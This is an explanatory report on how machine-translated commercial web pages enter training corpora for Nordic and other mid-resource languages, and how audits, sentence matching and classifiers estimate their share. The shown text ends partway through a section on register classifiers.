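# Machine-translated commercial text in Nordic and other mid-resource web data, and its effect on language models

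## Machine-translated commerce text and how it reaches training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a language mostly from web pages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict how text continues by processing an enormous amount of it. Engineers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text comes from web corpora, large collections that researchers and companies extract from crawled web pages. Many of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a long-running project that copies pages from across the web and provides the copies for free.

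English has trillions of tokens of web text. A mid-resource language, such as Danish, Finnish or Czech, has between a few billion and a few hundred billion. That is enough to train a model on but far too much for anyone to read, so developers use software to select pages. Some of the selected pages contain machine-translated commerce text, which is web text that sells or promotes something and that a program translated without any useful correction afterwards.

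### An invented example and a real one

The following Swedish product description is invented.

> Ljus herrjacka för fjäder. Nu du kan hålla dig torr hela dagen. Closure type: Zipper. Fit: Regular. Color: Navy.

The English original would have begun "Light men's jacket for spring. Now you can stay dry all day." The translation uses the wrong sense of two words. *Ljus* means light in colour, but the jacket is light in weight (*lätt*). *Fjäder* means a feather or a metal spring, but the original refers to the season (*vår*). A Swedish customer therefore reads about a pale jacket for feathers, although the listing gives the colour as navy blue. The second sentence keeps English word order, but Swedish puts the verb second, so it should begin *Nu kan du*. The attributes (closure, fit, colour) are still in English. Linguists call such traces of the source language translationese.

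Amazon's Swedish store had translation errors when it opened in October 2020 with 150 million products. It listed rapeseed products under the Swedish word for rape, and a greeting card with a rooster on it under a vulgar word for male genitals, according to DW's *Amazon's Sweden launch snagged by language errors* (2020). The American Translators Association attributed many of the errors to a translation program that could not handle English words with several meanings, such as "trunks". Amazon thanked people for pointing out the mistakes and promised to fix them, but a small shop with similar errors will probably never hear about them.

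### Why the pages exist

Machine translation costs very little. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing*, the company's language-model translator costs $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million characters of output, about the same as its standard service. Translating a 500-character product description costs about one cent per language, so a shop with 10,000 products could translate its catalogue into 20 more languages for about $2,000. A $10 profit on one sale would pay for 1,000 translated listings, so the shop has little reason to check whether a product is wanted in Finland before publishing its page in Finnish.

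Some sellers do not choose to have their listings translated. In *Editing Product listings in EU5*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, Seller_AjU17MszBo07g complained that the account automatically copied every product listed in England into Amazon's other large European markets, in translations that were never good. This is one person's complaint, but it shows how a catalogue can spread across languages without anyone intending to spam.

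Advertising is another motive, since a page can earn money from visitors who buy nothing. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and looked for those that are multi-way parallel, meaning that they appear in three or more languages as translations of one another. They then searched for the sources of 100 English sentences of opinion or conversation that existed in many languages. The great majority came from low-effort articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. The researchers found no sign that the articles had been translated into English, and inferred that somebody had written them in English and then machine-translated them en masse, probably for advertising revenue in both cases. For shops, this is only indirect evidence of an economic motive, because shopping made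 up about 1% of the English sentences that the study's linguists sorted by topic.

Both motives depend on visitors, and many visitors come through search engines. Google has changed its position on translated pages more than once. From 2010 its guidelines forbade site owners to translate pages automatically in order to rank in search. By 2018 its spokesman John Mueller was stressing intent, and he conceded that Google might not always recognise a machine translation (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Responds To Auto-Translated Content Spam Issue*, 2018). A broader rule followed in March 2024, and it covers mass-produced pages whether machines, people or both make them (Google, *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024).

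Google's current policy prohibits "scaled content abuse", which it defines as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". One listed example is scraping other people's content and transforming it automatically, including by translation, where users get little value from the result. Translation alone does not violate the policy. When the search consultant's blog GSQi asked about Reddit, which has published tens of millions of URLs with AI-translated content, Google replied in June 2025 that AI translation of helpful content is acceptable. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI* (2025) included the same statement. A shop that really has the jacket and ships it to Sweden is therefore probably within the policy, even if its Swedish is bad.

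### Shops, translations and spam

Studies of this subject count different things, and four of them are easy to confuse: honest shop pages, good translations, poor machine translations and outright spam. These categories overlap because some describe how the text came to be in Swedish and others describe why the page exists.

A legitimate shop page offers real goods, and a Swedish retailer may well have written it in Swedish rather than translated it. A good translation reads like ordinary Swedish, whether a person or a program produced it, and it may or may not sell something. Poor machine translation has the same faults as the jacket description. Amazon's store was full of it in October 2020, although the shop was legitimate. Spam exists to attract clicks or raise other pages in search rankings, and it can be written in faultless Swedish. Google's examples include doorway pages (which funnel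 searchers towards another page), casino pages on the expired web address of an elementary school, and text that hackers plant on other people's sites.

Machine-translated commerce text cuts across these groups. It includes any machine-translated text that sells or promotes something and that nobody usefully corrected, whether it comes from an honest shop or a spammer. It excludes spam originally written in Swedish, and it excludes the tips for boat owners unless they promote something. It also includes raw translations with no visible faults, which are the hardest kind to count.

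Researchers who label web pages also treat machine translation and commercial purpose as separate questions. The *Web register annotation guidelines* from TurkuNLP, a Finnish research group, sort pages by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as a news report or a recipe. Annotators first decide whether a page is machine translated or comes from a template. "Description with intent to sell" is a different label, much further down the list. A count of pages with that label therefore includes every well-written shop page and doesn't measure how much text was machine translated.

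A third label, "unnatural", comes from *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which presents a web corpus in almost 200 languages from a European academic consortium. The researchers asked readers to apply the label to keyword lists, heavy boilerplate and very obvious machine translation. Readers would probably mark the jacket for feathers as unnatural, but not a smoother translation of the same page. They would also mark a keyword list that had not been translated.

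### One page through the pipeline

Suppose the jacket page is online, with a few paragraphs on fabric and washing below the description. Two public pipelines show how the page could get into a training set. One produced HPLT 3.0, and the other produced FineWeb2, a corpus from the AI company Hugging Face (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). Both follow the same five steps.

A crawler finds new pages by following links. International shops often link each page to its versions in other languages, so a crawler that reaches the English jacket page can follow a link to the Swedish one. Thompson and colleagues warn that Common Crawl may for this reason find translations of pages it already holds more readily than other new pages. Google's penalties lower a page's search ranking or remove it from the results, but the page stays on the web, where crawlers can still find it. Site owners can turn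 crawlers away with a robots.txt file, and Google's documentation once had a section on using it to block automatically translated pages. Google has since removed the section to match the 2024 policy, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Removes Robots.txt Guidance for Translated Pages in Documentation Update*. FineWeb2 also applies a blocklist of web addresses at this stage, but the list targets adult content and would not exclude a jacket shop.

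Both pipelines then use a program called Trafilatura to extract the text from the page's HTML. It keeps the product description, which is the main text of a shop page, but usually drops the surrounding material, such as the menu of flags, the link to the English version and the code of any translation plug-in. This material can help identify machine-translated pages. The makers of ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules against common translation plug-ins remove most of their scraped pairs in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support. Such rules are of little use once only the plain text remains. Extraction also removes much of the page's provenance (who published the text, where, when and how they made it), although the address is usually kept.

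The next step is language identification, usually done by a simple, fast classifier that looks mainly at short sequences of letters. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, which gives each guess a confidence score, and discards documents that score below a threshold. The threshold is set for each language at the median score minus one standard deviation, but kept between 0.3 and 0.9. The jacket page should pass easily, because *fjäder* is a Swedish word whether or not it fits the sentence, and *Nu du kan* contains the same words as the correct *Nu kan du*. A long table of English attributes could lower the score, but a few lines of them under several Swedish paragraphs will hardly matter.

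The fourth step removes near-duplicates, which can include mass-produced pages. Both pipelines use MinHash for this. FineWeb2's version represents each document as the set of all its runs of five consecutive words. The overlap *J* between two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs across both. MinHash estimates this overlap from 14 groups of eight short fingerprints per document, and two documents count as near-duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴. The method catches 92% of pairs with an overlap of 0.8, but only about 5% of pairs with an overlap of 0.5.

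The Swedish page and its English original share almost no five-word sequences, so a comparison based on them would find almost no overlap. FineWeb2 doesn't compare the two pages anyway, because it removes duplicates within each language separately. It therefore treats a catalogue published in 20 languages as 20 original catalogues.

Deduplication can miss even two Swedish translations of the same page. A 100-word description contains 96 five-word runs. If a second translation program chooses a different word in ten well-spaced places, each change destroys five runs, leaving 46 shared runs out of 146 distinct ones. The overlap is then about 0.32, and MinHash has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of detecting the match.

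Deduplication catches exact copies, but FineWeb2's method can bring them back. Penedo and colleagues keep one document from each group of duplicates, record the group's size, and repeat some documents up to ten times in the training data. They repeat documents most often when the quality filter removes the least from groups of that size. In their French data, the filter removed more of the pages with no copies or huge numbers of copies than of those in between. A product description shared by a few sister shops could fall in that middle range and so be repeated in the training data.

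The last step is the quality filter, which mostly applies simple rules. FineWeb2 requires each document to contain at least two very common words of the language, and discards documents with too much repetition or with unusual word lengths or line endings. HPLT 3.0 scores documents on length, various "oddity" signals and whether the passages are in the same language as the whole. A bare list of keywords tends to fail such tests, but the jacket page has *för* and *kan*, full sentences and ordinary paragraphs. None of these rules checks whether words are used in the right sense or whether the page is selling something.

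A project on South Slavic languages shows that such pages survive automatic cleaning. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the sites that contributed the most text to their automatically cleaned crawls. They removed sites full of machine translation, generated text or broken characters, which held 15% of the texts in their 2024 crawl, compared with 1% in their 2021–2022 crawl. These figures include both commercial and non-commercial text.

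A stricter filter can also remove more good text. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags. For example, a filter that caught 90% of machine-translated commerce pages and wrongly flagged 5% of all other pages would have 95% precision on a test set where half the pages are unwanted. In a corpus where 5% are unwanted, its precision would fall to 49%, so about half of the pages it removed would be good text. Its recall would be 90% in both cases. Penedo and colleagues describe the same problem in language identification, where precision for small languages is often much lower on the real web than on a balanced test set.

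### Why the same spam weighs more in a smaller language

A translated catalogue is about the same length in every language, but the amount of text people write themselves depends on how many speakers there are and how much they publish. The token counts that Oepen and colleagues give for HPLT 3.0 show how much the amount of text varies between languages. The right-hand column gives the share of each language's text that one billion tokens of spam would make up.

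| Language | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 | Share of one billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 0.006% |
| Czech | 126 billion | 0.8% |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 1.4% |
| Norwegian | 52 billion | 1.9% |

The same billion tokens would make up about 300 times as large a share of the Norwegian corpus as of the English one. A large online store could contain far more than a billion. If each of the 150 million products in Amazon's Swedish store had a description of 100 tokens, the store would contain 15 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the size of the whole Norwegian corpus. A crawler is unlikely to fetch all of that, but a few large catalogues are enough to affect a corpus of that size.

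Repeating data during training makes the problem worse. Oepen and colleagues trained test models on 100 billion tokens per language and repeated the data of languages that had less. Each page in the Norwegian corpus would be used about twice, while any given page in the English corpus would have about a 1 in 160 chance of appearing in a random sample of 100 billion tokens.

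## What people found when they read samples of the data

Finding out how much spam the Norwegian corpus holds is harder than calculating what share of it a billion tokens of spam would be. The most direct way is to have people read randomly chosen pages. Reading is slow, so the samples are small. Each project has also given its readers different labels.

In the best-known early audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022), volunteers read samples from 205 corpora, each in one language or language pair, from five public collections. At least 15 corpora contained no usable text, and the worst problems were in the smallest languages. The volunteers mainly judged whether a line was real text in the right language, or a correct translation of the line paired with it. A fluent Danish advertisement would have passed whether a person or a program had written it, so readers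 have to look for subtler faults in languages the size of Danish or Czech.

### The HPLT inspections

For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues recruited native or fluent speakers of 23 languages to read between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen documents per language, 348 on average. The readers marked four faults: pornography, the wrong language, "artifacts" (stray menus, truncated text, headings run into the next line) and unnatural text, as defined earlier. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for about half of the languages.

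| Language | Unnatural | Pornography | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 7–11% | 2–4% | 15–20% |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 2–7% | 2–7% | 12–20% |
| Czech | 24–30% | 0–1% | 4–7% |
| Slovak | 4–9% | 0% | 11–19% |
| Croatian | 7–14% | 0–2% | 42–52% |
| Serbian | 6–27% | 0–6% | 48–75% |
| Greek | 2–5% | 0–1% | 31–37% |
| Catalan | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| German | 5–13% | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| French | 10–21% | 0–4% | 13–23% |
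| Japanese | 13–23% | 0–2% | 47–61% |
| English | 0–5% | 0–2% | 29–43% |

The 23 languages did not include Danish, Swedish or Icelandic, so the only Nordic results are for Finnish and Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. Finnish and Bokmål are also the only languages of the 23 whose interval for pornography starts above zero.

The label behind the Finnish figure of 7–11% also covers keyword lists and boilerplate, and it misses machine translations that read smoothly, so the figure is not an estimate of machine-translated commercial text. It is also a share of documents rather than of tokens, which are what a model trains on.

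### What the intervals allow for

Suppose a reader marks 35 of 348 documents as unnatural, which is 10%. The share in the whole corpus could be somewhat higher or lower, because a different random sample would have contained different pages. Oepen and colleagues calculated their intervals by inverting the binomial test, that is, by finding the range of true shares that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If the true share were 7%, only about 2% of samples this size would contain 35 or more unnatural documents, and if it were 14%, only about 2% would contain 35 or fewer. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7% to 14%.

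A common approximation gives nearly the same interval. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* documents, it is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 10% ± 3.2 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width requires reading four times as many documents. Five hits in 50 documents give an interval of 3% to 22%, and 100 hits in 1,000 give 8% to 12%. The widths of the published intervals suggest that readers saw roughly 300 Norwegian documents, between 600 and 1,000 Finnish ones, and only 50 or 60 Serbian ones.

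Of two Czech readers of the Czech sample, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%, but all of the findings above assume that every reader would classify the same documents the same way.

The two readers' figures, 34% and 1%, both fall outside the published Czech interval of 24–30%. If the readers divided the sample between them, an overall share of 27% means that the stricter one read about four fifths of it (0.79 × 34% + 0.21 × 1% ≈ 27%). If the lenient reader had read four fifths instead, the result would have been about 8%, close to the Finnish figure. The Czech figure, the highest for any language in the inspection, may therefore depend mostly on which reader read more of the sample.

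More documents would not have solved this. When *k* readers share *n* documents equally, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√(*σ*²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the readers' personal marking rates. The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first shrinks only with more readers. For Czech, the width of the interval implies a sample of around 800 documents, and sampling alone then contributes an error of about 1.6 percentage points. Two readers who are 33 points apart contribute about 16, ten times as much. Two people are a poor basis for estimating *σ*, and Oepen and colleagues probably mentioned this pair because the gap was so striking. But for a sample of 348 documents with a single reader and a 10% share, the two sources of error are equal as soon as *σ* reaches 1.6 points. It would be surprising if readers with such a loose definition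 agreed that closely.

This makes it risky to rank languages by these figures. The Finnish interval lies above the English one, but different people read the two samples. In the artifacts column, readers found artifacts in at most 3% of German documents and at least 29% of English ones, although the same software extracted all the text. German and English web pages are surely more alike than that. Oepen and colleagues attribute part of the variation between languages to fuzzy definitions and subjective judgement.

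### Comparing crawls instead of languages

The previous release, HPLT 2.0, allows a safer comparison. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspection of it in 22 languages. The sample for each language had 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls, which came from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, in 2012–2014 and 2017–2020. On average about 10% of the texts were unnatural, and in some languages up to 30% were. Pornography and text in the wrong language each made up 0–3% of the sample in most languages, but 7% of the documents in the sample for Nynorsk, the smaller written form of Norwegian, were not in Nynorsk.

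The midpoints of the HPLT 3.0 intervals average about 8%, compared with 10% for HPLT 2.0, but this may not be an improvement because the set of languages and the labels both changed. Readers of HPLT 2.0 had no separate category for artifacts, so they may have counted some broken menus and cut-off snippets as unnatural. The 10% was also measured after the HPLT 2.0 pipeline had removed pages whose HTML contained tags typical of machine translation.

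Differences between the four groups of crawls are easier to interpret. If a strict reader judges all four groups in a language, all four figures rise, so the effect largely cancels out when the groups are compared. Burchell and colleagues found that a text from the newer Common Crawl data was about half as likely to be unnatural as a text from any of the other three groups. They think this is probably because Common Crawl changed how it chooses sites. Since 2017 it has prioritised domains with high harmonic centrality, a score that tends to be low for spam sites and is higher for domains that other sites can reach in few links.

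The choice of sites is a better explanation for the drop than improved translation software. Smoother translations would also lead readers to mark fewer pages, but the same software was available to the publishers of pages in the Internet Archive's crawls from 2017–2020, and those showed no such drop. The share of bad text in a corpus therefore depends on the crawler as well as on the language.

### The Turku register corpora

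TurkuNLP's hand-labelled corpora suit this subject better, because their register labels keep machine translation and selling apart.

*Analyzing the unrestricted web* (Skantsi and Laippala, 2023) describes the largest Nordic collection, FinCORE, a random sample from a large crawl of the Finnish web. Readers with a background in linguistics labelled 10,754 texts. They could see each page's address and visit the site if it still existed. The labelling scheme came from an English corpus that had no class for machine translation. The Finnish team added one for machine-translated or machine-generated text because they found so many such pages.

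Skantsi and Laippala describe the class of machine-translated and generated text as similar in size to three others. One of these, "informational persuasion", made up 12% of the corpus, so machine-translated and generated text probably made up something like a tenth of the Finnish texts. Most of the informational persuasion was "description with intent to sell". In the English corpus, persuasive texts made up less than 2%, and Skantsi and Laippala attribute the gap to how researchers collected the pages. The English team used Google searches, which seem to return fewer sales pages than a crawler does. Studies that sample the web through a search engine will probably underestimate commercial text for the same reason.

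Examples in the supplement to *Analyzing the unrestricted Web* show how different selling text and machine-translated text can be. The selling text is in normal Finnish and comes from a dental supplier that promotes its Finnishness and its warehouse in the Herttoniemi district of Helsinki. The machine-translated text is an article about English cities with good football teams. Its first sentence uses *Etusivu*, which means a website's home page, where the original must have said that a city is home to a team. The sample offers nothing for sale, though the article may have been written to attract travellers or advertising.

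At most 270 texts, or 2.5% of the corpus, were labelled as both machine-translated and selling. Readers gave two labels to 810 texts. The most common pair was machine-translated text and review, followed by news report and selling. Machine translation combined with selling cannot have been more common than either of these pairs, so it accounts for at most a third of the 810.

This limit applies to the labels, and the true share of machine-translated commerce text could be higher. Readers gave a translated page a second label only when the translation was good enough to show what kind of text it was. A shop page in Finnish too poor to show this was therefore labelled only as machine translation. Many of the reviews may also promote a product. In the supplement's example, users of a JVC camcorder find it "very user-friendly" and very reliable. The Finnish case ending follows the model number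 after a space and a colon, as if a program had inserted the name into a template. Recognisable machine-translated commerce text could make up from a very small share of FinCORE to nearly a tenth of it, which would be most of the machine-translated class.

Persuasive texts were among the shortest in FinCORE on average, so they probably made up a smaller share of the tokens than of the documents.

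Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, combined FinCORE with similar corpora in other languages, mainly to train an automatic classifier. Their collection has 10,751 Finnish documents, 4,275 Swedish and 133 Norwegian, sorted into 25 classes. The Swedish and Norwegian pages come from Common Crawl. They show the Swedish class sizes only in a chart, so the 12% and the rough tenth apply only to Finnish, but they note that persuasive text was much rarer in English than in the other large corpora, which include Swedish. The Norwegian set is too small for estimates. If 13 of its 133 documents were machine translated, the interval would be about 5% to 16%.

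The Turku team also measured how often its readers agreed, which makes these corpora more trustworthy than a sample with one reader per language. Before any discussion, two Finnish readers chose the same labels for 80% of the texts, or 83% when only the broad classes counted. Agreement for Swedish was about the same, at 84%, measured on an earlier version of the corpus that had only the broad classes. In some older collections of random web pages, agreement was below 60%.

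Even so, readers can agree on 80% of texts overall and still agree poorly on one class. Suppose two readers each mark 100 of 1,000 texts as machine translated, but only 50 are the same texts. They disagree about 100 texts, which is half of the 200 disagreements that an 80% rate allows, yet each has rejected half of what the other found. Machine translation was probably one of the easier classes for the Finnish readers, because the examples in it are so bad. Once the team was satisfied with the agreement, a single reader labelled each remaining text, and the group settled the difficult cases together.

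### Volunteers in Denmark and Sweden

For Danish, the main evidence comes from FineWeb-C, a volunteer project that labelled pages from the FineWeb2 corpus. According to Hugging Face's *fineweb-c*, volunteers rated how educational each page was and flagged "problematic" content, meaning text that was malformed or in the wrong language. They labelled 1,000 documents each in Danish (18 volunteers), Swedish (8) and Finnish (7). Norwegian Bokmål and Faroese had 24 labelled documents each, and Icelandic had fewer than the ten needed for inclusion.

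The number of people who labeled each document varies a lot between languages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025) reports 2,573 Danish annotations, or between two and three per document. The Finnish volunteers submitted only 1,017, so almost every Finnish document had a single reader, and two people did four fifths of the annotating. If one of those two was as strict as the stricter Czech reader, the Finnish flags will reflect that strictness.

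An estimated 14% of the Danish and Swedish documents were flagged as problematic, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. This estimate comes from the test scores of Hugging Face's *scandi-fine-web-cleaner*, a classifier trained on these labels. According to its model card, each pass through the training data took 100 steps of 16 documents. That accounts for 1,600 of the 2,000 Danish and Swedish documents and leaves 400 for testing. The published scores fit a test set of that size only if 57 of its documents were problematic.

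This 14% is probably a poor guide to machine-translated commercial text. The model card describes the flagged content as garbled or in the wrong language, so a Norwegian page filed as Danish counts as problematic even if it is well written. The "jacket for feathers" page is in Swedish and most of its sentences are complete, so one volunteer might flag it as malformed while another might only give it the lowest educational rating. Neither the flag nor the rating records whether a page sells anything.

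### Why readers miss fluent translations

Readers can recognise a machine translation only by the traces it leaves. Skantsi and Laippala write that many machine translations are now of high quality, but that those in FinCORE were recognisable by their grammatical errors and lack of coherence. Readers would have put any translation without such errors in another class, such as reviews or sales descriptions. The dated examples in the supplement are from 2011 to 2014, before Google began to introduce neural translation in late 2016, so the readers were looking for output from much weaker software than shops use today.

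A better translation program would have turned the invented jacket description into *Lätt herrjacka för våren. Nu kan du hålla dig torr hela dagen.* This is ordinary Swedish, and no reader could tell from the text alone that it was a machine-translated product description.

One example in the supplement shows how translated text can end up under another label. In an interview written in Finnish, the head of a company called Lizarte explains why he hired a firm of cost-cutting consultants, which he first heard of at the chamber of commerce in Navarre, in northern Spain. The text reads like promotion for the consultants. The conversation almost certainly took place in Spanish or English, so a person or a program must have translated it. The readers correctly labelled the text an interview, but that label doesn't show that it was translated.

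Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take bad human writing for machine translation. A hurried reader could do this with another Finnish example, a question about fogged windows in a house from 1963 that has hardly any punctuation and sentences that run into each other.

Both kinds of mistake affect the final count. If a share *p* of the documents is machine translated, and readers recognise a share *s* of those and wrongly mark a share *f* of the rest, they will report

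*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose 10% of the documents in a corpus are machine translated, and readers wrongly mark 1% of the others as translated. If they recognise 90% of the translations, they report 9.9%, which is almost exactly right. If translation software improves until they recognise only 20%, they report 2.9%, although the amount of translated text has not changed. More readers and larger samples would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

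To estimate *s*, researchers need pages whose origin they already know. For example, they could mix known machine translations into the sample without telling the readers, then count how many the readers catch. Until somebody does this for recent Danish or Swedish web text, a low count of machine-translated pages could mean that the text contains little machine translation or that the translation is good enough that readers miss it.

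## Counts over whole web corpora

Readers can't recognize a fluent machine translation from the text alone, but the original may still be online, where a program can find it. Programs can also process every document in a corpus instead of a few hundred, which removes the sampling error. They still make errors of their own, such as mistaking keyword lists for translations, and these don't shrink as the corpus grows.

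### Matching sentences across 90 languages

The largest count of translated web text comes from Thompson and colleagues, who started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs. To build ccMatrix, researchers ran sentences from Common Crawl through LASER, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that translations of each other get similar lists. They then searched for each sentence's nearest neighbours in other languages. A pair scores highly if its two sentences are much closer to each other than to their other neighbours.

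Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into groups, working from the highest score to the lowest. Take the sentence "Now you can stay dry all day" from the invented jacket page. If its match with the Swedish version comes first, those two sentences start a group. When the English–Finnish pair comes up, the English sentence is already in a group, so the Finnish one joins it. A later Swedish–Finnish pair changes nothing, because both sentences are already in the group. They then removed near-duplicates within each language and counted the languages in each group.

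Under this rule, two groups can never merge. If the English and Swedish versions of a sentence form one group and the Danish and Norwegian versions form another, a later match between Swedish and Danish has no effect, and the method counts one sentence in four languages as two sentences in two languages each. The method therefore probably understates how many languages a sentence appears in.

The result was 6.4 billion unique sentences in 2.2 billion groups. The last two columns give the share of English sentences that linguists assigned to two of the topics.

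| Languages in group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Average translation quality | Conversation and opinion | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% | 1.2% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% | 0.7% |

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model that predicts how human judges would rate a translation. Thompson and colleagues applied it to random samples of a million sentence pairs in eight directions between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The scores fell in all eight directions as the number of languages rose. Machine translation is the most likely explanation, because a site that pays human translators for many languages has no obvious reason to accept worse work than a site that pays for one.

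The grouping might explain part of the drop. In a large group, the French and German sentences may have matched only through English and may differ in meaning. Larger groups also had higher LASER scores, which suggests closer matches, but LASER is biased toward machine translation. When Thompson and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same test sentences, LASER scored the machine translations about 2.8 percentage points closer to the original on average. The higher scores therefore fit the machine-translation explanation, but the bias also means that ccMatrix probably picked up machine translations more readily than human ones.

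None of this identifies individual sentences as machine translated. Laws, manuals and Bible verses also exist in many languages, often in careful human translations. The quality comparison included no Nordic languages.

The share in the shopping column is about 1%, and lower in the largest groups, but commercial text surely makes up more than 1% of what a crawler collects. The linguists were told to label what a sentence was about and ignore what kind of text it came from, so a shop's sentence about brake pads would probably have gone under vehicles. The corpus also contains each unique sentence only once, so a line that appears on a million product pages counts the same as a line from one blog post.

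### What the 57% is a share of

The last three rows of the "share of sentences" column above add up to 57% of a corpus that contains only sentences with at least one match in another language. A Danish blog post that nobody translated is not in that corpus, so the figure does not support the often-repeated claim that 57% of the web is machine translated.

In the underlying crawls, 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of unique French sentences had a match. If 57% of those matched sentences were multi-way parallel, multi-way parallel sentences would make up about 5% of all English sentences and 10% of all French ones.

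The 57% includes original sentences as well as translations. The 820 million groups with three or more languages contain 3,644 million sentences. If each group has one original, 2,824 million sentences, or 44% of the matched corpus, are translations. Some of those will be human translations.

Other errors lower the count. A translation has no match if its original has gone offline or the crawler never fetched it, and LASER misses a larger share of the true matches in smaller languages. The true share of machine-translated text in French could therefore be higher or lower than 17.5%.

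Thompson and colleagues plot results for individual languages but give no figures for the Nordic ones. The average sentence appears in 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text, and in 8.6 for the ten with the least. The Nordic languages probably fall between these averages. The study is good evidence that translated text makes up a larger share of web text in smaller languages, but it doesn't support a figure for Danish or Swedish.

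It is also old. The 32 snapshots date from December 2017 to February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Translation has since become cheaper and better, so there is probably more machine-translated text now, and it would be harder to detect with a quality score.

### Matched sentences in newer data

Oepen and colleagues searched HPLT 3.0, which includes crawls up to 2025, for sentence pairs between English and 28 other European languages. Their software translates each sentence roughly into English, uses the result to align documents, and filters out bad matches and duplicates. Danish had the most pairs, with 68.8 million, ahead of Czech with 57.9 million, although Czech has nearly twice as many speakers. Icelandic had 5.5 million and Nynorsk only 0.2 million. Swedish was not among the 28 languages.

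Oepen and colleagues also give the corpus size for seven of the languages, so readers can calculate how dense the matches are.

| Language | Tokens in corpus | Pairs with English | Pairs per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 126 billion | 57.9 million | 460 |
| Ukrainian | 81 billion | 45.4 million | 560 |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 47.6 million | 650 |
| Norwegian | 52 billion | 34.7 million | 670 |
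| Catalan | 22 billion | 17.6 million | 800 |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 2.6 million | 820 |
| Galician | 3.1 billion | 3.5 million | 1,140 |

The density rises at every step as the corpus gets smaller. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in older data with different software. It fits the idea that publishers put the same material into every language, whatever its size. It would also arise if speakers of small languages published more in English alongside their own language, and the pairs don't show which side is the original.

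Assuming a Finnish sentence averages 30 tokens, 650 pairs per million tokens come to about 2% of the Finnish text. This is far below the 17.5% for French, mainly because the two projects used different rules. Oepen and colleagues matched Finnish sentences only with English ones and filtered out pairs that looked like poor translations. A mistranslation like "a jacket for feathers" could easily be filtered out, so the worst machine translations may be missing from this count.

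### Recent counts and detectors

Counts of machine-translated text for single languages are rare. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, includes one for the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual corpus from Common Crawl. The count is based on web addresses that seemed to belong to the Yiddish versions of sites with automatically generated versions in many languages. At least 29.8% of the documents (42,765) appeared to be machine translated. Another 21.9% were Hebrew pages that the language identifier had mistaken for Yiddish.

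Counting pages by address can catch fluent machine translations that a reader would miss, because they have the same kind of address as bad ones. The method works best for languages like Yiddish. Few companies would pay a translator for a Yiddish version of their site, so a Yiddish language code in an address is itself a reason to suspect machine translation. Many foreign companies sell in Denmark and commission proper Danish text, so a Danish code alone is not enough to raise suspicion. Yiddish also has far less web text than any mid-resource language, so the 30% can't be used as an estimate for Danish or Finnish. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for a Nordic language.

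Another approach is to train a detector on the text alone. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tests large language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and smaller classifiers on legislative, conversational and medical text. According to the paper, detectors generalise poorly in low-resource languages because translation quality varies so much between languages, subjects and translation systems that the clues are inconsistent. Accuracy measured on medical text may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on product pages.

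Detectors of AI-written text can also misclassify human writing that has been machine-translated. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark of such detectors for Central European languages, describes a 2023 experiment in which Weber-Wulff and colleagues took texts that people had written in seven languages, including Swedish and Czech, and machine-translated them into English. Detectors wrongly flagged these translations more often than texts that people had written in English. A count of "AI-generated" pages may therefore include machine-translated human writing, and it shouldn't be used as a count of text composed by chatbots.

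### Sorting a corpus by register

Most of what is known about the commercial share of whole corpora comes from the classifier that Henriksson and colleagues built from the hand-labelled register collections. They started with XLM-R Large, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and trained it further on labelled documents in English, Finnish, Swedish, French and Turkish. The classifier takes the first 512 tokens of a document and scores them for 25 classes, nine broad and 16 narrower. A document gets every label whose score passes a threshold, so it can have several labels or none.

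Henriksson and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

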